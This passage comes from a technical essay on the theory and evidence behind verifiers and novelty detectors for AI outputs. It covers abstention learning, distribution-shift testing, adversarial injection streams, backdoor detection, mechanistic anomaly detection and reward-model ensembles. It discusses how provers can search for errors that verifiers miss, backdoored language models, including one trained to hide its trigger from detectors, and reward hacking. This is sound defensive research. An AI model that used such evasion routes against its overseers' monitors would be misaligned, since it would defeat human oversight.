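The bound on errors holds even if the adversary knows *h* and the algorithm's code. Rejectron chooses where to abstain only after the adversary has committed to a batch of test inputs, so the adversary can't respond to that choice. So even if a prover trained against the verifier for many rounds, wrongly labelled answers would never exceed a share ε of any batch. None of the image detectors had a guarantee like this, but it depends on strong assumptions.

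### The price in examples

With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 training examples, √(*d*/*n*) is about 0.03, while *d*/*n*, the rate for ordinary learning without a change of source, is 0.001. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal here. In the theorem for PQ learning, the bound on needless abstentions is

√(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*,

and the bound on errors is twice as large. For 95% confidence, this allows needless abstentions on 29% of *P* and errors on 57% of *Q*. Reducing the first number to 1% would take about 14 million labelled examples. The bound for a single batch has smaller constants, but it still allows 17% for each kind of failure.

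A better algorithm could improve the constants but not the square root, and more unlabelled inputs don't help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this by constructing hard problems in which *P* and *Q* are known in advance, so the learner could generate unlabelled inputs itself.

When an adversary chooses the batch, the lowest combined rate that any learner can guarantee depends on the size of the training set or the batch, whichever is smaller. For *d* = 10 and a batch of 1,000 answers, √(*d*/1,000) is 0.1, so more training data can't reduce the combined rate much below 10%, again ignoring constants.

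### Assumptions a verifier may break

Like KWIK learning, PQ learning requires the true rule to be in the known class. In the example with gaps, counting the test inputs in each gap limits the learner's errors only if there is a single positive interval. Suppose there are instead 100 short positive intervals, each in a different gap and containing 100 test inputs. No gap exceeds the limit, so the learner answers "negative" for all 10,000 test inputs and is wrong every time.

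For mathematical proofs, nobody can list the candidate rules. A builder could choose a very large class, such as everything a big neural network can compute, but the number of examples needed grows with the class's VC dimension, *d*. If *d* is one million, a 1% target takes about 10 billion labelled examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee is weaker when even the best rule in the class makes some errors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if this rule is wrong on a fraction η of both the training and the test data, no learner can guarantee that its rates of error and needless abstention are both below √(η/8), however many examples it has. If η is 1%, this limit is about 3.5%.

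The rule must also stay the same between training and testing. Whether a proof is valid doesn't change, but a company may revise its policy on harmful conversations. The verifier's training labels would then be wrong for some familiar inputs, and comparing unlabelled inputs could not reveal this.

Finally, the learner has to examine test inputs in batches. This suits a prover in training, which usually produces many answers before each update, but not a chatbot that has to respond immediately. A nightly check of the chatbot's conversations could still find a cluster of suspicious ones.

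### The price in computation

Rejectron needs an optimiser that can find the best rule in a class even when the labels contradict each other. This task, called agnostic learning, is very hard even for some simple classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) asked whether PQ learning needs so much computation.

"Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift" proves that PQ learning, in which the learner may abstain on test inputs drawn from an arbitrary distribution, is as hard as reliable learning, up to polynomial factors. A reliable learner faces arbitrary label noise but only has to avoid one kind of error. It must find a rule with almost no false positives that misses only slightly more positives than the best such rule in the class. It must also be able to do the same with the two labels exchanged.

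Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data. It then divides the inputs into two slices, according to whether the classifier labels them positive or negative. In the negative slice, it trains a reliable learner to pick out test inputs while picking almost no training inputs, and it abstains on whatever this learner picks. It repeats this until the learner finds hardly anything more, and does the same in the positive slice.

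The slicing is needed because a single detector for the whole space may not exist. Suppose every rule in the class splits the plane with a line through the origin. The training inputs are two opposite points, *u* and −*u*, and the test set adds another opposite pair, *v* and −*v*. A line through the origin separates *v* from −*v*, so no rule in the class can flag both. After slicing, each part contains only one of them, and a rule can flag it.

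Within the negative slice, the true rule would be a good detector. It marks as positive the test inputs that the classifier wrongly labelled negative, and it marks very few training inputs because the classifier is mostly right about those. The detector therefore needs to recognise only the inputs the classifier gets wrong, not everything unfamiliar. Unlike Tramèr's reduction, this link between detectors and classifiers doesn't require a distance between inputs.

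The proof in the other direction turns a PQ learner into a reliable learner. It uses the negative examples in the noisy data as the training set and the positive ones as the unlabelled test set. The PQ learner must accept most of the negatives and label them correctly. A rule that calls an input positive whenever the PQ learner abstains or answers "positive" therefore has few false positives.

Two families of rules help show how hard PQ learning is. One is parity rules, which check whether an odd number of certain yes-or-no features are present. If a learner knows that 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, it can add the two inputs, feature by feature and ignoring carries, to infer that 101 has label 1. It can't infer the label of 100 from these examples, so it abstains. This method is a PQ learner for parities, whereas parities are so hard to learn from noisy labels that several cryptographic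 systems rely on that difficulty.

A conjunction is positive when every feature on some unknown list is present. Conjunctions are easy to learn from clean data, but a PQ learner for them would also yield an efficient learner for DNF formulas, which are rules such as "A and B, or C and not D". Researchers have looked for an efficient DNF learner since 1984 without success.

| Task | Parities | Conjunctions |
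|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, clean labels | Easy | Easy |
| PQ learning or reliable learning | Easy | Probably hard |
| Learning with arbitrary noise | Probably hard | Probably hard |

So learning when to abstain, if test inputs may come from any source, appears to take more computation than learning to judge familiar inputs. "Probably" in the table means that a result depends on widely held but unproved assumptions. The results also concern the worst possible distributions, and real data may be easier to handle.

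### Rejecting a whole test set

A less ambitious goal is to assess the test set as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced a model for this called TDS learning. The learner either rejects the test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier with low error on it. It must accept if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

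This is efficient for several classes of rules if the training data follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. One method compares the test set with the training data on the averages of the features, of products of two features, and so on up to some limit. If any average differs too much, the learner rejects the test set. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. For suitable classes, the matching averages ensure that a polynomial that fits the training data also fits the test data.

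Even with simple training data, certifying a classifier for a new test set can be much harder than learning it. One example is the class of rules over *k* yes-or-no features in which adding a feature never changes the answer from yes to no. If training inputs are uniformly random, ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√*k* time, but Klivans and colleagues proved that any TDS learner needs roughly 2^*k*. For 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a thousand steps compared with 10^30.

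For arbitrary training data, judging a whole test set is no easier than judging single inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed how to build a PQ learner from any TDS learner in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. If the TDS learner accepts the test set, its classifier already has low error, so the PQ learner doesn't need to abstain.

If the TDS learner rejects, its rejection can be used to get information about individual inputs. Suppose it accepts a set of 100 training inputs 99% of the time and a set of 100 test inputs 49% of the time. If the training inputs are replaced with the test inputs one by one, the probability of acceptance falls by 50 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by at least half a point. Running the learner with different inputs in that position and the other 99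 fixed gives a very weak detector for single inputs. The algorithm combines many such detectors to divide the input space into regions. In each region, either the TDS learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from one of the two sources. The PQ learner abstains in the regions where nearly all the inputs are test inputs.

The hardness results for PQ learning therefore also apply to TDS learning. They cover halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, because every conjunction is a halfspace.

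Klivans and colleagues found a way around this for halfspaces by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. With enough queries, it can estimate the weights very precisely. Suppose the threshold is zero, the true weights and every input are vectors of length 1, and the estimated weights are within 0.01 of the true ones. The two weighted sums then differ by at most 0.01. If the estimated sum is more than 0.01 from zero, its sign must be right, however strange the input. The learner abstains on inputs in the band within 0.01 of zero. If too many training inputs fall in this band, it transforms the data to spread them out and repeats the process on those that remain.

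This learner decides where to answer without using the test inputs, so it can judge them one at a time as they arrive. For a verifier, the equivalent of a query would be an expert checking an answer that the builder designed. This suggests that a budget for human labels may help more if the builder can choose what to label, although the proof covers only halfspaces.

### Streams with injected inputs

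Many verifiers have to judge answers as they arrive, without such queries. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which some inputs come from a fixed "clean" distribution and an adversary injects the others. In each round, the learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label, but it is never told which inputs were injected. Its error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on clean inputs. Abstentions on injected inputs don't count, so the adversary can't raise the total just by injecting more inputs. The clean inputs make this problem easier than KWIK learning, in which an adversary may choose every input.

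Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give nearly optimal methods for this setting. If the learner knows the clean distribution, the idea is to make predictions while mistakes are still informative. Return to the exam with an unknown pass mark, and let marks be any number from 0 to 100. At each point, there is a range of marks for which the learner can't yet tell whether the script passes. Let ρ be the probability that a clean script falls in this range. The method computes a potential,

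1 + βρ,

where β is a number that the builder chooses. For each new script, it works out what the potential would become if the script passed and if it failed. If both values exceed three-quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the outcome with the higher value.

Suppose β = 1,000. The potential starts at no more than 1,001 and can't fall below 1. Every mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, so the learner makes at most 24 mistakes, however many scripts the adversary injects. The learner abstains only when fewer than one clean script in 1,000 falls in the undecided range, so it rarely abstains on a clean script.

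For a class with VC dimension *d*, the potential has more terms, which measure how freely the remaining rules can label groups of several clean inputs. Over *T* rounds, the guarantees are

mistakes ≤ *d* ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3), and expected needless abstentions ≤ 2*T*/β.

For *d* = 5 and a million rounds, setting β to a million limits the learner to about 240 mistakes and two needless abstentions. Lowering β to 10,000 reduces the limit on mistakes to 160 but raises the limit on needless abstentions to 200. The bounds hold even if the adversary adapts to everything the learner has done. Goel and colleagues' method also handled a known clean distribution, but its mistake bound grew with *d*² instead of *d*.

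The problem is much harder when the clean distribution is unknown, because the adversary can distort any estimate of it. For example, it can skew the observed frequencies by flooding the stream with copies of one input. Blanchard and colleagues instead count the groups of past inputs whose labels would still be undetermined if the learner ignored the labels it has seen for them. Injected copies don't reduce this count. If the adversary fixes its injections in advance and the learner balances mistakes against needless abstentions, the number of each is on the order of √(*dT*), or about 2,200 for the same stream.

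No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a stream of many blocks, each with its own kind of input. One block is clean and the adversary has injected the rest, but the learner cannot tell which block is clean. New inputs are risky to label in every block. A learner that answers them makes mistakes throughout the stream, and it can avoid those mistakes only by abstaining in the clean block too.

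The figure of 2,200 describes how fast the numbers grow and isn't a forecast. In this example, the explicit bound allows about 15,300 mistakes, while the proven minimum for mistakes and needless abstentions combined is only about two. The difference in growth is clearer. If the stream is four times as long, the balanced rate doubles, while a learner that knows the clean distribution may make only about 24 more mistakes.

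A prover in training adapts its answers, so a bound for injections fixed in advance doesn't cover it. Blanchard and colleagues also give a bound for adaptive injections from an unknown distribution, but it contains very large extra terms. For linear rules in five dimensions, one of these is *p*⁵ log⁵ *T*, where *p* is the number of dimensions and *T* is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, this term is more than a billion even without its constant, so the bound gives no information about a stream of that length.

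These results support one of the early arguments for novelty detection, that a builder can study the training data before any prover exists. In practice, the builder would learn the clean distribution from a large, uncontaminated sample, and knowing that distribution greatly reduces the harm an attack can do. However, the theorem assumes exact knowledge of the distribution, which no sample provides.

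Feedback is a bigger obstacle. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with processors that predict which branch of a program will run next and soon get the correct answer. The learner with a known distribution needs feedback on every mistake, but doesn't need labels after abstaining. A verifier usually gets the opposite, because people check the answers on which it abstains and leave the accepted ones alone. If mistakes go unreported, the learner's undecided range never shrinks, and a prover can keep using the same error.

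### Detecting a planted error

In the results so far, abstaining safely is at least as hard as ordinary learning. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) describes a detection problem that can be strictly easier than learning. An attacker starts with a function and makes a copy that gives a different output on one input, called the trigger, but behaves the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered copy with its trigger, and must say which. A random process chooses the trigger, and the attacker's method must work for most of the triggers that process could choose.

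If the defender can learn functions of this kind, it can also detect the trigger. It labels some random inputs with the function it has received, trains its own copy on them, and flags the input being tested if the copy and the function disagree on it. Suppose the attacker changed the function on at most one input in a million, and the defender trains on 1,000 inputs. The chance that these include a changed input is at most 0.1%, so the defender almost always learns from the original function's labels. If its copy is wrong on 1% of inputs, it misses at most about 1.1% of triggers and raises false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

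The converse fails, and the researchers give decision trees as a natural example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, each tree has at most 100 leaves, and the altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 100 million. The defender can flag any input that ends at a leaf reached by at most one input in 10,000. With at most 100 leaves, this falsely flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

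It also catches at least 99% of triggers. A random trigger has at least a 99% chance of reaching a common leaf in the original tree, meaning a leaf that more than 1 in 10,000 inputs reach. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both this leaf and the trigger's leaf in the altered tree. The fraction of inputs that reach both is at least the product of the fractions that reach each, so if this product is at most 1 in 100 million, the altered tree's leaf must be rare. The defender only has to follow one path through the tree, whereas a learner needs enough examples to cover all the leaves.

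This advantage has limits. Christiano and colleagues show that if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can succeed for general programs, because the attacker can hide the change.

These defences work because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that the defender's copy is likely to get wrong. With decision trees, it would pick a rare exception that the original tree handles correctly and remove the questions that identify it. The trigger would then end at a common leaf, and the defender would pass it. A prover can choose in this way, and it would search for rare exceptions that the verifier never learned.

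## From 2021: whether a robust novelty detector needs a world model

Every new input differs from the training data in some way, so a novelty detector has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. Renaming a variable leaves a proof intact, for example, but reversing an inequality may not, and telling these changes apart requires some knowledge of proofs. Arguably, then, a robust detector needs a world model, an internal representation of how the things described by the data behave, which it can use to predict unseen cases.

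*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model. When they edited it, even to positions outside the training data, the predicted moves changed to match. After enough moves, nearly every game is a sequence that no training set contains, so a detector of unseen sequences would flag nearly all games. A network that keeps track of the board could flag only the illegal moves.

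### Rarity depends on the description

No amount of training data is enough to determine which differences matter. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proved this for detectors that flag inputs with a low probability density.

Suppose a workshop makes square tiles with sides of up to 1 metre, and the density of the side length *x* is 2*x*. A tile with a side of 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and one with a side of 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so the detector treats the small tile as more unusual. Now describe each tile by its area, *z* = *x*². A change of coordinates divides the density by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old one:

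density of *z* = 2*x* / (*dz*/*dx*) = 2*x* / 2*x* = 1.

Every tile is now equally dense, so density gives no basis for flagging any of them. If someone records the fourth power of the side instead, the density becomes 1/(2*x*²), which is 50 for the small tile and about 0.6 for the large one. The ranking reverses although the tiles are the same.

Replacing each value of a single continuous variable with the share of the data below it makes the density equal everywhere, provided the original density is positive. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to many variables. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues also fails in the new coordinates, because every point has exactly the average log-density. Knowing the overall distribution in the new coordinates doesn't help either, because with two or more variables, some change of coordinates swaps the densities of a chosen familiar point and a chosen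 outlier without changing the overall distribution.

Ordinary coordinates can also mislead, not only unusual ones such as the fourth power of a tile's side, and model builders rarely choose coordinates with novelty detection in mind. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, about one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey and the rest are shades of black. Most people would pick out the white pixels. But the shades of black cover a range of colours 1,000 times as large as white does, so white and black have the same density, and a perfect density model flags only the grey.

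The proof covers continuous inputs, but written answers are discrete. Relabeling texts doesn't change their probabilities, but someone still has to decide which texts count as the same input. Suppose the training source produces a correct answer in 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and a wrong answer in a single wording with a probability of one in 10,000. The wrong answer is ten times as likely as any single wording of the correct one, but 100 times less likely than the correct answer when texts are grouped by meaning.

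A ratio of two densities avoids the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. If tiles from elsewhere are equally likely to have any side length, the ratio is 2*x* whether one measures sides or areas. To use the ratio, the builder must guess where unfamiliar inputs come from. That guess requires much less than a world model, so the proof supports only the weaker claim that a detector needs some knowledge beyond its training data.

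### What familiar examples can teach

Learning theory can address how much more knowledge the detector needs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study a learner that trains only on familiar examples. At test time, an unknown share α of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar source. With enough examples, the learner must approach the lowest error that any rule in its class can achieve, for every possible pairing of familiar and unfamiliar sources.

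Fang and colleagues found a condition that every solvable case must meet. For each pairing and each α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

This means that some rule must do both jobs about as well as the best rule for each job alone. Suppose the task is only to tell the sources apart. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side is positive if the sources overlap. For example, suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, unfamiliar ones are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and both are equally common. An input between 1 and 2 is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar, so every rule gets at least 25% of all inputs wrong.

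If any pairing of sources can occur, novelty detection is therefore impossible to learn with any class that contains at least two different ways of flagging inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that learning remains impossible even when the sources don't overlap, if the class has a finite VC dimension (normally enough for ordinary learning), can flag any given input and has no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept. They prove similar results for AUROC.

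If the familiar and unfamiliar sources don't overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of up to 1,000 characters form a finite set, but this helps little in practice. An unseen text could belong to either source, so the learner would have to memorise nearly everything the familiar source produces.

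The positive results hold only when there are limits on which familiar and unfamiliar sources can be paired. If there are finitely many possible familiar sources and the inputs are bounded, learning succeeds exactly when each familiar source has a single rule that is nearly the best both on that source and against every unfamiliar source that might be paired with it. Ruling out the pairings that break this condition requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar sources.

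Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered these theorems too pessimistic, given how well many detectors do in practice. Fang and colleagues' definition requires a single number of examples to be enough for every pairing. Garov and Chaudhuri also studied "non-uniform" learning, in which the learner can draw as many examples as the particular source requires.

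Even without overlap, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pairing. If 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 16%, not much better than the 20% error from accepting everything. In one of the paper's examples, the familiar source can produce any number between 0 and 1 except one, and the unfamiliar source always produces that one. A finite sample of familiar numbers leaves almost every number as a candidate for the missing one.

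Non-uniform learning does succeed when every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from anything the familiar source can produce. A learner given τ can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, we can say in advance how many examples are enough, but the number may be enormous. Suppose each input consists of several measurements, each with a range of ten times τ. Dividing the space into cells of width τ gives ten cells when there is one measurement and ten billion when there are ten. If the data fill this space, the learner needs examples near most of it.

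Other learners rely on the shape of the familiar region. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the learner can safely accept everything between its examples. The learner can still fail badly. If 99% of the data lie exactly on the edge of a disc, the polygon formed by any finite sample contains at most 1% of the data. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this learner succeeds non-uniformly if the familiar data have a density, which prevents them from concentrating on the edge.

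These learners use a distance or a shape rather than a world model, so the results refute the claim that every reliable novelty detector needs one. But the conditions of these results are a poor fit when the inputs are proofs, since an invalid proof can differ from a valid one by a single character. If distance is measured in character edits, τ must then be less than 1, so the learner accepts only exact copies of its training examples.

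### Evidence that broader knowledge helps

A detector usually gets its broader knowledge from pre-training on large and varied data. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan tested this on near outliers in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, a vision transformer pre-trained on a much larger collection of photographs raised the best AUROC from 0.85 to more than 0.96. Part of the gain may have come about because that collection includes many of the animals and vehicles that the test treats as unfamiliar.

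Later, Yucen Li and colleagues found that scale brought only slow gains when unfamiliar objects looked similar to familiar ones. In the audit by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a vision transformer that had detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly did no better than chance once those images were altered. Better features can therefore help a detector catch natural outliers without making it robust.

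An agent with a model of its surroundings can also measure novelty by how much an observation would change that model. Le Lan and Dinh mention exploration methods in reinforcement learning that approximate this measure, and note that it doesn't depend on coordinates. Television static is different every time, but once an agent has learned that static is random, seeing more of it doesn't change the agent's model. A prover poses a harder problem than exploration does, because it can search for wrong answers that get a low novelty score.

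A causal model can also distinguish anomalies that are equally rare. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a causal graph to separate false readings from real changes in how a system works. For example, when a freezer's thermometer shows 10°C, the reading is probably wrong if the food is still frozen, but the freezer has probably failed if the food has thawed. Telling these cases apart requires knowing that temperature affects food.

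The method closest to verification scores an input together with a model's answer. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, work with networks that predict physical quantities, such as how a wave will move. They train a second network, a diffusion model, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. It then estimates the joint likelihood of a new input *x* and the first network's prediction *ŷ*:

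log *p*(*x*, *ŷ*) = log *p*(*x*) + log *p*(*ŷ* | *x*).

The first term on the right measures how familiar the input is, and the second measures how plausible the prediction is for that input. The method flags anything more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a few training examples, usually 32 in the wave experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve, this flags about 7% of familiar inputs.

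In that experiment, the starting waves differed in how many frequencies they contained and how quickly the higher ones faded. Some test waves fell outside the training ranges. Prediction errors were clearly larger where the joint likelihood was lower, and the flagged waves tended to be those on which the predictor did worst. The same diffusion model also worked for three other predictors with different architectures.

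Raonic and colleagues give a formula that links likelihood to error but describe it as heuristic. Their score is still a density, so the coordinate argument applies to it. The second term also partly acts as a verifier. If the question is 17 × 23, a model that reliably assigns a higher likelihood to the correct answer, 391, than to 381 has learned some arithmetic. If the model hasn't learned this, the joint score can't separate the two answers, and a prover can look for errors that score well.

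### A theorem about acting well

Certified detectors and PQ learners also have limited guarantees that don't require a world model. Richens and Everitt's main theorem is that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned a causal model of its environment, which might seem to support the view that a robust novelty detector needs a world model.

A causal model records which variables affect which others, so it can predict the result of an intervention, whereas an ordinary probability distribution only records what tends to occur together. In the theorem, an agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision. Someone may intervene in the environment, such as by fixing a variable at some value, and the agent knows which intervention has taken place. The agent's regret δ is the best possible expected utility minus its own.

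If the regret is zero for all mixtures of such interventions, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence its utility. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to δ. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment. It also excludes a few finely tuned cases.

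The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor who can't examine her patients gains 2 by treating someone who is ill, loses 3 by treating someone healthy and gets 0 for doing nothing. She should treat everyone if more than 60% are ill. Now suppose an intervention makes a share *m* of the patients ill and leaves the rest alone. If a share *p* was ill to begin with, the share who are ill becomes *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. If an ideal doctor starts treating at *m* = 50%, then 0.5 + 0.5*p* = 0.6, so *p* must be 20%.

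Further interventions show what causes the illness. If exposing everyone to a chemical lowers the switching point, the chemical makes people ill. If making everyone cough doesn't change the switching point, coughing isn't a cause, even if ill people often cough.

In general, a good detector's decisions reveal less than a good agent's, so the theorem doesn't carry over to detection. An agent must find the right action after each intervention, and that action varies, whereas a detector can respond to every change by flagging the input.

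Suppose a detector has learned perfectly how often illness and coughing occur together. The same frequencies could arise because illness causes coughing or because coughing causes illness. A detector based only on these frequencies would be identical in both cases, so it can't encode which one causes the other. The causal direction would matter only if the detector also had to predict how an intervention would change the data.

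Combining the verifier and the detector into one agent doesn't close the gap, because this agent can abstain. Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1, a right one 0 and an abstention *c*. A system that always abstains has learned nothing, yet its regret is at most *c* under any intervention. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a good approximation only when the regret is small compared with the utility at stake. Here the utility at stake is also at most *c*, because no policy can improve on always abstaining by more than that.

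The theorem becomes relevant if the system must maintain high coverage after every change and abstain only where the best possible policy would. But that would require the system to adapt, which a novelty detector is meant to make unnecessary. *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continue this line of work and also concern agents that act.

### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

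A detector might not need its own world model if it can use the knowledge inside the verifier. Mechanistic anomaly detection attempts this by looking for outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, proposed it in 2022.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a network that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Normally, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the network may still predict a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason. An ideal detector would flag the tampering even if the picture looked ordinary. It would not flag an unusual scene, such as a visitor in fancy dress, as long as the diamond's presence still explained the picture.

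*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on two language models trained to answer in two ways. Each model answered correctly if the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and used a faulty rule if it contained a "Bob-like" one. The detectors learned from the model's internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to recognise Bob-like reasoning on hard questions with new names.

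The best detector, which could also use the unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked on every model and task. On Llama, average AUROC was below 0.8 for every type of task except arithmetic, and often close to chance.

The best detector did about as well when both rules led to the same answer (0.93 on Mistral, 0.81 on Llama) as when they led to different ones (0.96 and 0.77). It was therefore responding to the change in reasoning, or to something that accompanied it, rather than to errors themselves. Detection had usually been easier with a single Alice and a single Bob, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that detectors had partly relied on the names.

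Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead test whether two answers depend on the same parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. Change the model's parameters slightly at random, many times.
2. Each time, record the loss on the test input, counting the model's original answer as correct, and the loss on a set of trusted inputs.
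3. Flag the test input if its loss correlates only weakly with the trusted ones.

If a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, small changes to its parameters should affect its output in similar ways for all pictures of aeroplanes. The effect should be different for a picture that it labels "aeroplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern. Such a pattern is a backdoor trigger, which an attacker has trained the model to respond to.

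Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defences against backdoors from 0 to 1, where a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. Cutting an attack's success rate from 95% to 5% while lowering ordinary accuracy by four percentage points would give 0.93. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and image data set, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. They chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender without examples of the attack couldn't do. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the average was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier method.

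On language models, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. One model had been trained to hide its trigger from detectors that read internal activations. On that model, the new method scored 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best earlier detector and 0.66 for the Mahalanobis distance. This wasn't an adaptive attack on the new method, though, because the training targeted activations rather than the correlations the method uses.

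Backdoors are also an unusually favourable test because they are separate mechanisms that someone has added, whereas a verifier can make an error with the mechanism it uses for everything else. In the parable about tanks, the network labels a sunny picture of an American tank as Soviet because the picture is bright, which is also why it labelled the Soviet tanks correctly. A detector of unusual reasons should therefore not flag the picture. It would also miss the error if a verifier accepted an invalid proof because the verifier never checks the symbol that makes the proof invalid.

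Mechanistic anomaly detection is more promising against inputs that activate a different mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report preliminary evidence of this from images altered by an attacker, which formed separate groups from clean images. But the method needs trusted inputs on which the model reaches its answers for sound reasons. A verifier's correct verdicts alone don't establish that its reasons are sound, as the tank network's correct answers on its training pictures show.

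### Whether detection is still the simpler target

How much information a detector needs depends on the differences it has to detect. Someone who wants to flag Swahili conversations can describe what makes them unfamiliar without knowing which conversations are harmful. A suitable distance measure, pre-trained features or a sample of outside data may be enough, in which case detection is likely to be easier than verification.

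This advantage shrinks when a prover makes errors in a familiar style. The Othello network could recognise an illegal move in a new game because it has learned which moves are legal, but then it could reject the move directly, and calling it unfamiliar adds nothing. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance aligned with the true labels has the same problem, since it could already be used to classify inputs.

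A detector with partial knowledge might know that inequalities matter and variable names don't, but be unable to check an inequality. Most new proofs that use inequalities contain some it has never seen, so it would still have to send nearly all of these proofs to the slower check or judge which inequalities are sound.

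## From 2023: novelty signals in verifiers of model-written answers

Verifiers of written answers usually start from a large pre-trained language model, so they have more of the background knowledge a detector needs than most of the image networks did. Chatbot developers mostly use a verifier called a reward model, which scores an answer by how likely people are to prefer it. The chatbot is then the prover. As training raises the chatbot's scores, its answers become less and less like the human-rated answers the reward model was trained on. Researchers call it reward hacking when the scores go up but the answers don't get better.

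### Disagreement as a sign of novelty

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. If it gives the two answers scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, its estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting settings. Members learn to score familiar answers similarly, but their scores for other answers can differ, so disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar answer. Suppose all five members give one answer 0.8, while one member gives a second answer 5 and the other four give it 0. The second answer has the higher average, 1, but its scores have a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives 0.8 for the first answer and −1 for the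 second, so the prover gains nothing by fooling a single member.

Scores from different members may not be comparable, because the formula depends only on the gap between two scores. A member could add 10 to all its scores for a prompt and still make the same predictions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty to training that keeps each pair's scores centred on zero.

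They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On new pairs of summaries from the familiar source, the largest models picked the preferred summary about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. But when two models with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 newly generated summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been near-ties, so the clearer evidence is that the models' rankings diverged further as a prover trained against one of them, especially if the models had different pre-training.

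### Errors that every member shares

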